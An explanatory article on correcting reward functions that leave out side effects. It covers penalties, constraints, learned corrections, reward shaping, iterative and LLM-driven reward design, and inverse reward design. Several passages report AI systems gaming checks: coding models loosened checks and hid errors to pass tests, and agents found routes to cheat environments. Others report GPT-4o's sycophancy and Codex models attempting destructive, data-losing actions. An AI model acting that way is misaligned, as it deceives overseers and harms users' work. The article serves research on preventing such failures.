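# Corrective terms for side effects that an AI objective leaves out

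## What a stated objective leaves out and what a corrective term does

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. People write the rule that produces the numbers, usually with only the main goal in mind, such as getting a box across a room. They leave out most of the things they would mind losing along the way. When the trained system then breaks something, people commonly add a term to the rule, such as a penalty for breakage. Researchers disagree about how to choose these corrective terms and whether they still work once a system becomes very good at finding high scores.

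### Rewards, weights and policies

At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to that transition. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Many definitions reduce later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying the second reward by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and the system is trained to find a policy with a high expected return.

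Designers usually build a reward from features rather than writing a separate reward for every possible move. Features are measurable properties of what happens, such as steps taken, boxes delivered, or vases broken. Each feature gets a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. A feature the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, whether the designer thought it didn't matter or forgot it.

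The stated objective is the reward function or goal that the system receives. Many papers call it the proxy. The true objective is everything the designer cares about in the outcome, whether or not it is written down. An omitted factor is part of the true objective but missing from the stated one.

### How factors go missing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change the system causes that its task does not require. A designer who anticipates this can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that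 covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so a system may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world partly reflects what people want.

Suppose a car is instructed to get a passenger to the airport as fast as possible. Travel time is the stated objective. Obeying traffic rules, keeping acceleration bearable and keeping everyone in and around the car alive are unstated objectives that matter more than saving time. Some are missing because nobody thinks to mention them, just as taxi passengers don't think to ask the driver to keep them alive. Others are hard to measure. A sensor can detect a heartbeat, but health is harder to measure, and the office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues imagine cannot keep interrupting people to ask whether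 each stray object belongs to someone.

An objective can also leave out a factor because that factor never varied in the observed examples. If every practice drive ends with the passengers unharmed, a reward that includes their survival fits the records as well as one that ignores it. This limits what a system can learn about unstated objectives from examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. That reward is a corrective term for one specific side effect, the loss of the user's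 edits. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of any single term.

### The missing part as a term

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the gap as a sum:

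true reward = stated reward + g

Here g is a correction that can take a different value for each move. The equation assumes nothing, since g is whatever remains after subtracting one reward from the other. It is useful when the stated reward is correct for nearly every move, because g is then zero nearly everywhere and may be much easier to find than a whole reward function.

They call a stated reward misspecified when the best policy for it earns a lower true return than the best policy for the true reward. An omission meets that definition only if it changes which policy is best. One of their test cases is a simulated pandemic in which the stated reward omits the political cost of lockdowns. The policy that maximises this reward keeps restrictions tight even when infections are low.

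For example, a robot crossing a room earns 20 on arrival and loses 1 per step, with no discounting. The shortest route takes 10 steps and breaks a vase, which the designer would count as a loss of 15. A 14-step route avoids the vase but soils a rug, a loss of 8. A 17-step route damages nothing. The stated returns are 10, 6 and 3, and the true returns are −5, −2 and 3, so the stated objective ranks the routes in reverse order. The correction g is −15 on the move that breaks the vase, −8 on the move that soils the rug, and zero on every other move.

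The designer does not have g. The designer has a broken vase, and responds with the simplest form of correction, a weighted penalty.

| Penalties in force | Vase route | Rug route | Clean route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 3 | Vase route |
| Vase 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | Vase route |
| Vase 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Rug route |
| Vase 15 | −5 | 6 | 3 | Rug route |
| Vase 5, rug 8 | 5 | −2 | 3 | Vase route |
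| Vase 15, rug 8 | −5 | −2 | 3 | Clean route |

A vase penalty of 3 lowers the robot's score but doesn't change its behaviour. A penalty above 4 makes the robot switch to the rug route. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the route again, because the rug route still scores 6 and the clean route scores only 3. The switch raises the true return from −5 to −2, and a designer who counts only vases would consider the correction a success.

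The robot won't take the clean route without a second correction, for the rug. But adding that correction can undo the first one, as the fifth row shows. A vase penalty of 5 was enough to send the robot over the rug when the rug had no penalty. With a rug penalty of 8, the same 5 is too small, and the robot goes back to breaking the vase. It takes the clean route only when the vase penalty exceeds 7 and the rug penalty exceeds 3. These thresholds are well below the true harms of 15 and 8, but they depend on there being only these three routes and could fail in another room.

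Weights in large systems interact too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traced part of this behavior to training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

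### Limits instead of prices

Penalty weights that work can be hard to find when an agent must meet several requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues tested this in a small video-game arena in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and trained a new agent for each combination. With the marker alone, all seven weights met the requirement, and many of those agents also did well at the task. With the marker and the lava, two of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid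 might have included one that worked, but it would have required more training runs.

Their alternative is the second form of correction, a constraint. The designer states a level, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time", and the system seeks the highest return among policies that keep to it. A common way to solve such a problem is to maximise

return − λ × (cost − limit)

where the cost measures how much of the unwanted thing happens and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that training itself adjusts. The system improves its policy under the current λ. If the policy exceeds the limit, λ goes up; if the policy has room to spare, λ comes down, though never below zero. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that freezing λ at its starting value gives the ordinary fixed penalty back. A multiplier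 is a weight, then, but the designer chooses the outcome and training looks for the weight.

In the room with the vase, the multiplier λ for a limit of zero broken vases starts at 0. The robot breaks the vase, so λ rises, and once it passes 4 the robot switches to the rug route. If the designer then adds a limit of zero soiled rugs, the rug's multiplier rises until the robot returns to the vase route, which makes the vase's multiplier rise again. Both keep rising until the clean route scores best, so nobody has to know the 7 and the 3 to set the multipliers.

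Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints are more than a convenience, because sometimes no penalty weight gives the desired level of compliance. A weight sets the tradeoff between the task and the requirement, and the level of compliance is only a by-product. Their example is to make cos(x) as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some level between 0 and 1. The right answer lies strictly inside the range. With a penalty of c × sin(x), any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which stays further below the limit than necessary and makes cos(x) as large as possible. The multiplier method found the right answer at every level they tried, provided they damped the updates enough to stop λ from oscillating. They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible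 decision, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

They accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint when a factor is a soft preference, something to trade off against the task. The vase is arguably such a factor, since a designer who sets the penalty for breaking it at 15 would accept the breakage to save 16 steps. At the other extreme, *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets a robot's ordinary reward to zero and expresses the whole task as constraints, so the multipliers supply all the relative weights.

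None of this helps with a factor that nobody has named. For example, a limit on damage to vases does not protect the rug. One response is to penalize change to the world in general, which researchers call an impact penalty. Another is to use people's judgements to fill in g.

### Learning the adjustment

In the third form of correction, the designer keeps the stated reward and fits g to data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues represent g with a neural network and train it on comparisons in which an evaluator looks at the records of two complete runs and picks the better one. They assume that the evaluator picks run A over run B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(A − B)), where A and B are the runs' corrected returns. The probability of picking the run with the higher return therefore rises from one half, when the returns are equal, to nearly one when the gap is large. Training adjusts g until the corrected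 returns fit the evaluator's choices.

Many different adjustments would account for the evaluator's choices, because raising the preferred run's return has the same effect on the comparison as lowering the rejected run's. The method therefore adds two pressures to training. One keeps the correction, g, near zero on pairs that the stated reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to pairs that the stated reward ranks wrongly, and keeps g near zero for the preferred run so that the correction falls mainly on the rejected one. This second pressure is based on a guess that designers more often give high reward to bad moves than low reward to good ones. The method relaxes both pressures as training goes on, in case the guess is false. In the published experiments, a simulated evaluator made its choices using the known true reward, which is an easier test than human evaluators would be.

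If an evaluator prefers the clean run to the vase run, the correction for the vase must lower the vase run's score from 10 to below the clean run's 3, so g there must be less than −7. This one comparison produces a stronger penalty than the designer's first attempts, and nobody has to choose a number. It gives no information about the rug until the evaluator also compares a run that soils the rug.

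### An addition that cannot repair anything

Designers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only on arrival may wander for a long time before it first succeeds, so the designer also rewards progress along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it has the same form as a correction, since both add a term to the stated reward. In the classical arrangement, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes it, the system trains on the sum, but the designer still judges it on the original reward alone. Designers who use shaping therefore assume that the stated objective is right, whereas they add a corrective term because they think it is wrong.

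Careless shaping can change what the system learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added term, and identified a form that is safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add

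F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A system that walks in a circle gains potential on the way out and loses it on the way back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which the reward left out this loss. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

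The proof that potentials are safe relies on the intermediate potentials cancelling over a whole run. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the shaped return then equals the original return, plus the discounted potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. The first state does not depend on the policy. For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the condition that the potential of every final state must be zero. Every policy's return from a given start then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

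This guarantee prevents the designer from using a potential to protect the vase. Suppose the designer sets the potential at 15 while the vase stands and 0 once it has broken. Breaking the vase now subtracts the correct amount, 15, from the return. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so a robot that arrives with the vase intact loses the same 15 at the end. The three returns become −5, −9 and −12, and the robot still breaks the vase. If the designer instead lets an intact vase keep its potential at the end, the correction works, but it is then an ordinary vase penalty and the guarantee no longer holds.

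*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any transformation of another form, apart from rescaling the reward, can make the best policy worse in some environment unless the designer knows more about that environment. A corrective term must change the best policy to correct anything, so it has to be one of the additions that aren't guaranteed to preserve that policy. Whether the change is an improvement depends on facts about the room that the theorem does not cover.

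### Two meanings of "ideal"

An idealised objective is deliberately simplified, much as a physics problem leaves out friction. It states the main goal as if pursuing it affected nothing else. "Earn 20 on arrival, lose 1 per step" is an idealised objective for the robot, and it would be the right one in an empty room.

The fully informed objective is what the designer would endorse with all the relevant facts and enough reflection. It contains more than the designer can write down today, whereas the idealised objective deliberately contains less. It can also differ from what the designer currently cares about, because people value things on mistaken grounds. Suppose the designer valued the vase at 15 because they believed it was an antique, but would value it at 2 on learning that it was a copy. The vase route is then worth 8, against −2 for the rug route and 3 for the clean one, so the uncorrected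 robot was already on the best route. Penalties of 15 and 8 would accurately reflect the designer's judgement at the time, but they would send the robot the long way round, on a route worth 5 less.

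## Correcting the objective by trial and revision

Most designers state a reward, train a system on it, watch what the system does, and add or reweight a term when they dislike what they see, rather than trying to list the omitted factors in advance. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked research teams that train simulated cars how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error.

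### Why designers wait to see

The main argument for trial and revision is that designers can notice an omission much more easily than they can predict it. Predicting it means running through everything the system might affect, but a designer watching a recording will recognise a soiled rug even if they never thought about rugs beforehand. Comparing behaviours is also easier than measuring them. Knox and colleagues point out that people struggle to score behaviour consistently, but can sometimes easily say which of two drives was better.

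Training also narrows the search for harmful omissions. An objective leaves out an enormous number of things, but the best policy for that objective never affects most of them, so leaving them out does no harm. A well-trained system comes close to that policy, so its behaviour shows the designer which omissions matter in that environment. A designer who relies only on imagination may spend a long time on risks that the system would never have run into.

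Watching the system can also change what the designer wants. A person who asks for a fast ride may realise how much they value comfort only after a jerky one. Knox and colleagues criticise trial and error, but they accept revising the reward when observed behaviour changes the designer's understanding of good performance. They also accept trial and error for shaping terms, which help the system learn but are not part of the objective.

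The driving research offers some support for correcting a reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed, such as a reward for progress that a car could collect by circling forever. They suspected that trial and error was the reason, since a designer who saw a car do this would fix the reward before publishing.

### The loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, divides the process into five stages. First, someone writes a candidate reward, usually a weighted sum of features. Before training, they check at least that the code runs, and sometimes that the reward scores recordings of successful runs above recordings of failures. Then they train a policy on the reward. Next, they evaluate the policy by eye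 or with a separate measure of success. Finally, they keep the best candidate, decide what to change, and start again.

The evaluation needs a measure other than the reward itself, because a well-trained system gets a high return whether or not the reward is right. It also has to distinguish a bad reward from incomplete training. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of a run that contains the bad behaviour with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original run scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour and needs revising. If it scores lower, the system has not yet learned what the reward already favours, and adding another penalty would not fix the incomplete training.

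In the room with the vase, the loop can get from no penalties to the clean route in four rounds of training. The designer finds out about the rug when the robot soils it in the second round, and never has to imagine a harm before it happens.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) also gives the search a formal statement, which goes back to work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009:

best reward = the R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R))

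Here A(R) is the policy that a particular training procedure produces from the reward R, and F is the measure by which the designer judges that policy. The formula does not require R to match the true objective. A reward can score highest because it suits one learning algorithm, one set of environments and one length of training. That does no harm if the designer keeps only the resulting policy, but it becomes a problem when someone trains for longer or uses the reward in a new setting.

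### How experts fare at it

Booth and colleagues watched experts go through this loop of trial and revision in a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

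The experts tried about four different rewards each, and 53% submitted one whose best policy failed the task in some layouts of the grid. One such reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for that reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because an agent there earns 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. The designer had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, as 83% of the experts did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run.

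These experts knew the true objective exactly, so they had no omitted factor to discover. Every available algorithm could learn from that objective directly, yet 97% of the experts added shaping terms. The study therefore mainly shows designers introducing faults as they tune, which is a different failure from overlooking a side effect.

But it also shows that designers can miss a fault even when they watch the agent. Each time an expert trained a new agent, the game used one of 12 possible layouts for the food and water. Of the submitted rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who trained four agents saw at most four of the layouts, and may never have seen the one in which the reward failed.

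Booth and colleagues also found overfitting. Of 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that scored 138,092 under one of them for a reward that scored 1,031. This test discards the algorithm the expert had chosen, so the final reward may still have been the best one for the expert's own set-up. A separate experiment without people suggests that the problem is common. It ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

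Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and closely studied the rewards used in ten of them. For nine of those ten, they could work out the return of two simple runs, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

The other two failed a stricter test, which asks how much risk a reward tolerates. For example, suppose that arriving earns 100, a crash comes to −50 and staying parked earns 0. If the car arrives with probability p, driving breaks even with parking when

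100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on two trips out of three then scores as well as one that never leaves. Knox and colleagues converted these break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

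Trial and error can easily lead to weights like these. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic collision penalty teaches it to stay parked. A designer who wants to see some driving then lowers the penalty until the car moves. The lower penalty suits the car's skill at that moment but becomes too lenient as the car improves. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car learns.

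These studies describe practice from several years ago, and researchers have since built tools for the evaluation stage. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of runs matches a human stakeholder's. The paper warns that the metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this work from tuning rewards to learning them, so the correction comes directly from the person's comparisons.

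### Language models as reward writers

Language models now write and revise many rewards. In Eureka, a system from 2024, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, and gives the model a summary of how each component of that reward changed during training. The model then writes the next batch. In one recorded run, the task was to press a button with a robot arm. All eight rewards in the batch passed the checks before training, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded. This spread is a good reason to test rewards by training policies on them.

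*A Bird's-Eye View* introduced BIRD, a shared test bed for systems of this kind. It implements 14 published methods and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest.

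The researchers then switched 30 design choices on, one at a time, in three of the methods. Four clearly helped:

- judging each candidate by the point in training at which its policy scored highest on the candidate's own reward, instead of by the final policy;
- giving the model summarised feedback;
- ranking candidates by success at the task;
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work.

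The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They included tips on reward engineering, access to the simulator's source code and larger populations of surviving candidates. The researchers also tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks, which led to two combined methods. These methods ranked first and second across the whole set of tasks, with or without the tasks used in development.

Revising guesses using feedback from behaviour can help when the first guesses don't already solve the task. With a budget of 16 candidates, seven of ten robot-arm tasks came out about the same whether the candidates were generated in one batch or over several rounds. On the other three, which were harder, a single batch did worst and more rounds did better.

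However, the gains shrink in later rounds. The researchers say this is because most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly retune the weights and seldom change the structure. They measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward that came with the simulator. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods measured had a distance of about 0.2, and the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for all four. The distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The policies still improved, so the search was finding rewards that trained better policies without getting closer to the simulator's own reward.

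That objective had faults too. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. In one task, a simulated care robot scratches a patient's itch. A policy that scored well on the simulator's reward at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The simulator's reward includes terms for contact force, so the objective had not omitted it, but those terms did not prevent a high score.

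On the tasks where humanoid robots had to walk and crawl, nine of 67 policies earned at least three quarters of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed forward. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. There were only two raters, and both worked on the study, but few people would call these movements walking. The failure was less common on other tasks. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips that the raters marked high for completion got very low marks for naturalness.

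### Hand-added terms in current language-model training

The same practice continues in language model training. *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's October 2026 report on two models of that name, describes several hand-written terms in detail. Much of the training consists of coding tasks, where the model is rewarded for passing the tests. That reward doesn't account for how long the model takes to pass them, so Xiaomi added a length penalty.

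The model attempts each task 16 times. If enough of the attempts succeed, the training system takes a chosen percentile of the lengths of the successful ones as a reference length, L. A successful attempt of length ℓ then loses

X × [clip((ℓ/L − 1 − δ)/(s − δ), 0, 1)]^k

where X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length that goes unpunished, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and k sets how steeply it rises. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With made-up settings of X = 0.3, δ = 0.2, s = 1.2 and k = 1, and a reference of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a solution of 17,000 tokens is 70% too long and loses 0.15.

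The conditions on this penalty prevent two side effects. Failed attempts are not penalised for length, so the model gains nothing by keeping them short. Hard tasks, where few attempts succeed, have no length penalty either, so the model is free to explore. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the penalty improved generalisation and curbed rapid growth in length. Total token use still generally rose along with the scores.

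A second set of penalties covers faulty steps, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or writing a malformed command. An attempt can contain these and still pass the tests, in which case ordinary training would reinforce the faults along with everything else. Xiaomi's rules mark the faulty tokens, which get no credit if the attempt did better than the average of its group and extra blame if it did worse. This would tip the overall balance towards blame, and too much blame can make the model's output increasingly random, so the system then shifts credit and blame among the unmarked tokens to keep the totals about the same.

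Penalties can also come from a list of requirements. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to build small web applications and subtract a penalty for every requirement that an application violates. The size of each penalty depends on how important the function is and how badly it fails. They count only the most severe finding under each requirement, which limits how often the same fault is penalized twice. They also cap the total penalty so that a working application with many faults always scores above one that doesn't run.

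*RLVP* (Li and Shi, July 2026) sets out rules for writing such penalties. It deals with agents that make phone calls and handle accounts for people. These agents can complete a task while breaking a rule such as "do not call outside business hours," and breaking it may even help. The method keeps the reward for the outcome and attaches a penalty to the specific action that breaks a rule.

They advise designers to penalise a specific bad action that a program can detect, and never a lack of progress, since a system can avoid all unproductive steps by doing nothing. The outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. Each penalty should come with a credit for the compliant action, and the system must be able to find that action during training, if necessary from a few demonstrations. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file.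 No agent trained on rewards alone learned to do this, because none tried the required step and so none earned the credit. One demonstration raised the success rate to 100%.

Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for every failed proof step and no outcome reward for finishing a proof. In all three runs its success fell to essentially zero, because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing. Adding a reward for progress rescued one run of three. Training with an outcome reward can drift the same way if it learns from differences between attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails, the outcome reward gives no direction, and the penalty may be the only thing left to learn from. On a customer-service benchmark, generic rules unrelated to what the customer wanted also drove the model into inaction.

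Results were much better with the outcome reward in place. On a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained on outcomes alone took 3.71 harmful actions per episode, while one trained with the penalty as well took 0.66. The second model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. Both models rarely solved the tasks, with success rates of about 12% and 10%, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty would lower the performance of a model that usually succeeds. Li and Shi also chose their penalties by hand and describe finding them automatically as an open problem.

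### Harms that nobody notices

This method corrects only the harms that someone notices. A designer who never sees the hard layout, or doesn't look at the patient's arm, has no reason to revise the objective.

Defenders of trial and revision can reply that designers don't have to wait for harm to occur. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that finds environments likely to expose a fault in the current reward and shows them to the designer. In tests with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how hard they looked. The useful environments often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

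Xiaomi does something similar on a large scale. Before training, it had an agent look for ways to cheat in its coding environments, closed the gaps the agent found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. The agent found many routes that nobody had seen in earlier training. During training, auditors kept checking the model's work, and a grader cancelled the reward for confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of attempts. Separate audits of code that passed its tests honestly found a problem that the test results would not have revealed: models trained without a grader to compare solutions increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass.

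So the objection is partly right, though weaker than it first seems. The 2% counts only the cheating that the auditors could confirm. An audit also depends on what the auditor can perceive, and a video does not show contact force. Human ratings of completion correlated only weakly with the simulator's score in the care-robot tasks (0.36), compared with 0.78 in simple robot-arm tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tested a language model as the judge. Its error nearly doubled on the highest-scoring policies, the ones a designer is most likely to keep. Trial and revision also requires that the first failure be tolerable. Breaking a simulated vase does no harm, but an agent that makes a real phone call cannot undo it.

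Even when the harm is visible, trial and revision may not correct the objective. *Reward function design a starter pack*, an essay on rewards for a future artificial general intelligence, grants that even an ideal reward may have settings that are very hard to predict without trial and error. But it argues that searching among possible rewards doesn't help if all of them are bad. The language models that write rewards provide some support for this argument, since their later rounds mostly retune the weights of existing terms. If none of those terms measures the omitted factor, retuning them won't add one that does.

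## Inferring the missing terms from the designer's reward and judgements

Some researchers infer the missing terms from evidence that people have already given or could easily give. A designer reveals something about the true objective by writing a reward, picking the better of two runs, or telling a robot that it may move a box. On this view, the stated objective is evidence about what the designer wants, and a system goes wrong when it treats that objective as the full definition of what the designer wants.

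### A reward written with one environment in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on the lawns and paths she expects, but she never thinks about lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it literally will drive through lava when that is the shortest way.

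"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot should infer the true objective behind the reward its designer, Alice, wrote. The inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The robot works out which true objectives would have led Alice to write this reward and not another. People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

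Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights that Alice wrote. Let φ(w̃) be the feature totals, such as steps taken and squares of grass crossed, that the robot produces on average when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ(w̃))

The product w*·φ(w̃) is the true return of the behaviour that her reward produces. The number β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

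P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior, the probability of those weights before anyone sees the reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and Alice could have written only two rewards. One sends the robot along a 10-step path that crosses four squares of grass, and the other along a 14-step dirt path. She writes the second. If the true penalty for each square of grass is an extra 2, the dirt path is worth −14 and the grass path −18, so with β = 1 she would make this choice 98% of the time. If there is no penalty for grass, the dirt path is still worth −14 but the grass path is worth −10, and she would make this choice 2% of the time. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely should now be 98% sure that she minds the grass.

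Her choice gives no information about the true weight of lava. Neither path touches lava, so the lava total in φ is zero for both rewards, and the formula always multiplies that weight by zero. If the prior treats the weight of lava as independent of the other features' weights, the probabilities for it do not change. A literal reading of the same reward would set the weight to zero with certainty.

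The protection covers only factors that the training behaviour did not affect. Suppose the training room contained a vase, the robot broke it, and Alice kept the reward even though a different one would have saved the vase. The formula treats her choice as evidence that she doesn't much mind the loss. If she failed to notice the broken vase, her mistake makes the robot more confident that breaking vases is acceptable.

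### Planning with an uncertain weight

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still drive through it. Suppose each step is worth −1 and each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. One route takes 8 steps and crosses two lava squares, and another takes 12 steps and goes around. The lava's expected value is zero, so the expected returns are −8 and −12, and a robot that maximises expected return takes the route through the lava.

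Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a cautious planner. It draws a set of possible weights from the posterior, the probabilities that come out of Bayes' rule, and chooses the run ξ that has the best worst case:

maximise over ξ: the minimum over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

The route through the lava could be worth −28, while the detour is worth −12 whatever lava turns out to be worth, so the robot takes the detour.

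In tests, this planner was substantially more robust when it picked a separate worst set of weights for every step instead of a single set for the whole run. This is probably because one sample that penalizes lava heavily is then enough to make the planner avoid lava. With a single set, the same sample has to penalize every kind of dangerous terrain heavily.

The other detail was the reference point, the set of feature values that counts as zero. Adding the same constant to every option's features doesn't change their ranking in ordinary planning, but it can change which option has the best worst case. An option whose features all happen to be zero is worth exactly 0 under any weights, so it beats every option worth less than 0 under at least one sample of the weights. The planner therefore needs a less arbitrary zero, and the average features from training worked best. That choice steers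 the robot towards the kind of behaviour Alice approved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it worked well because the test maps resembled the training maps.

The experiments used grid maps and a simulated designer. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs that touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector but no reason to trust any particular weight on it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. This setup is a simple model of reward hacking. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both versions.

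The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. When Alice fitted her reward directly to those numbers, the inference worked about as well as it had with a detector. Every method did worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then assigned rewards to the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as a target.

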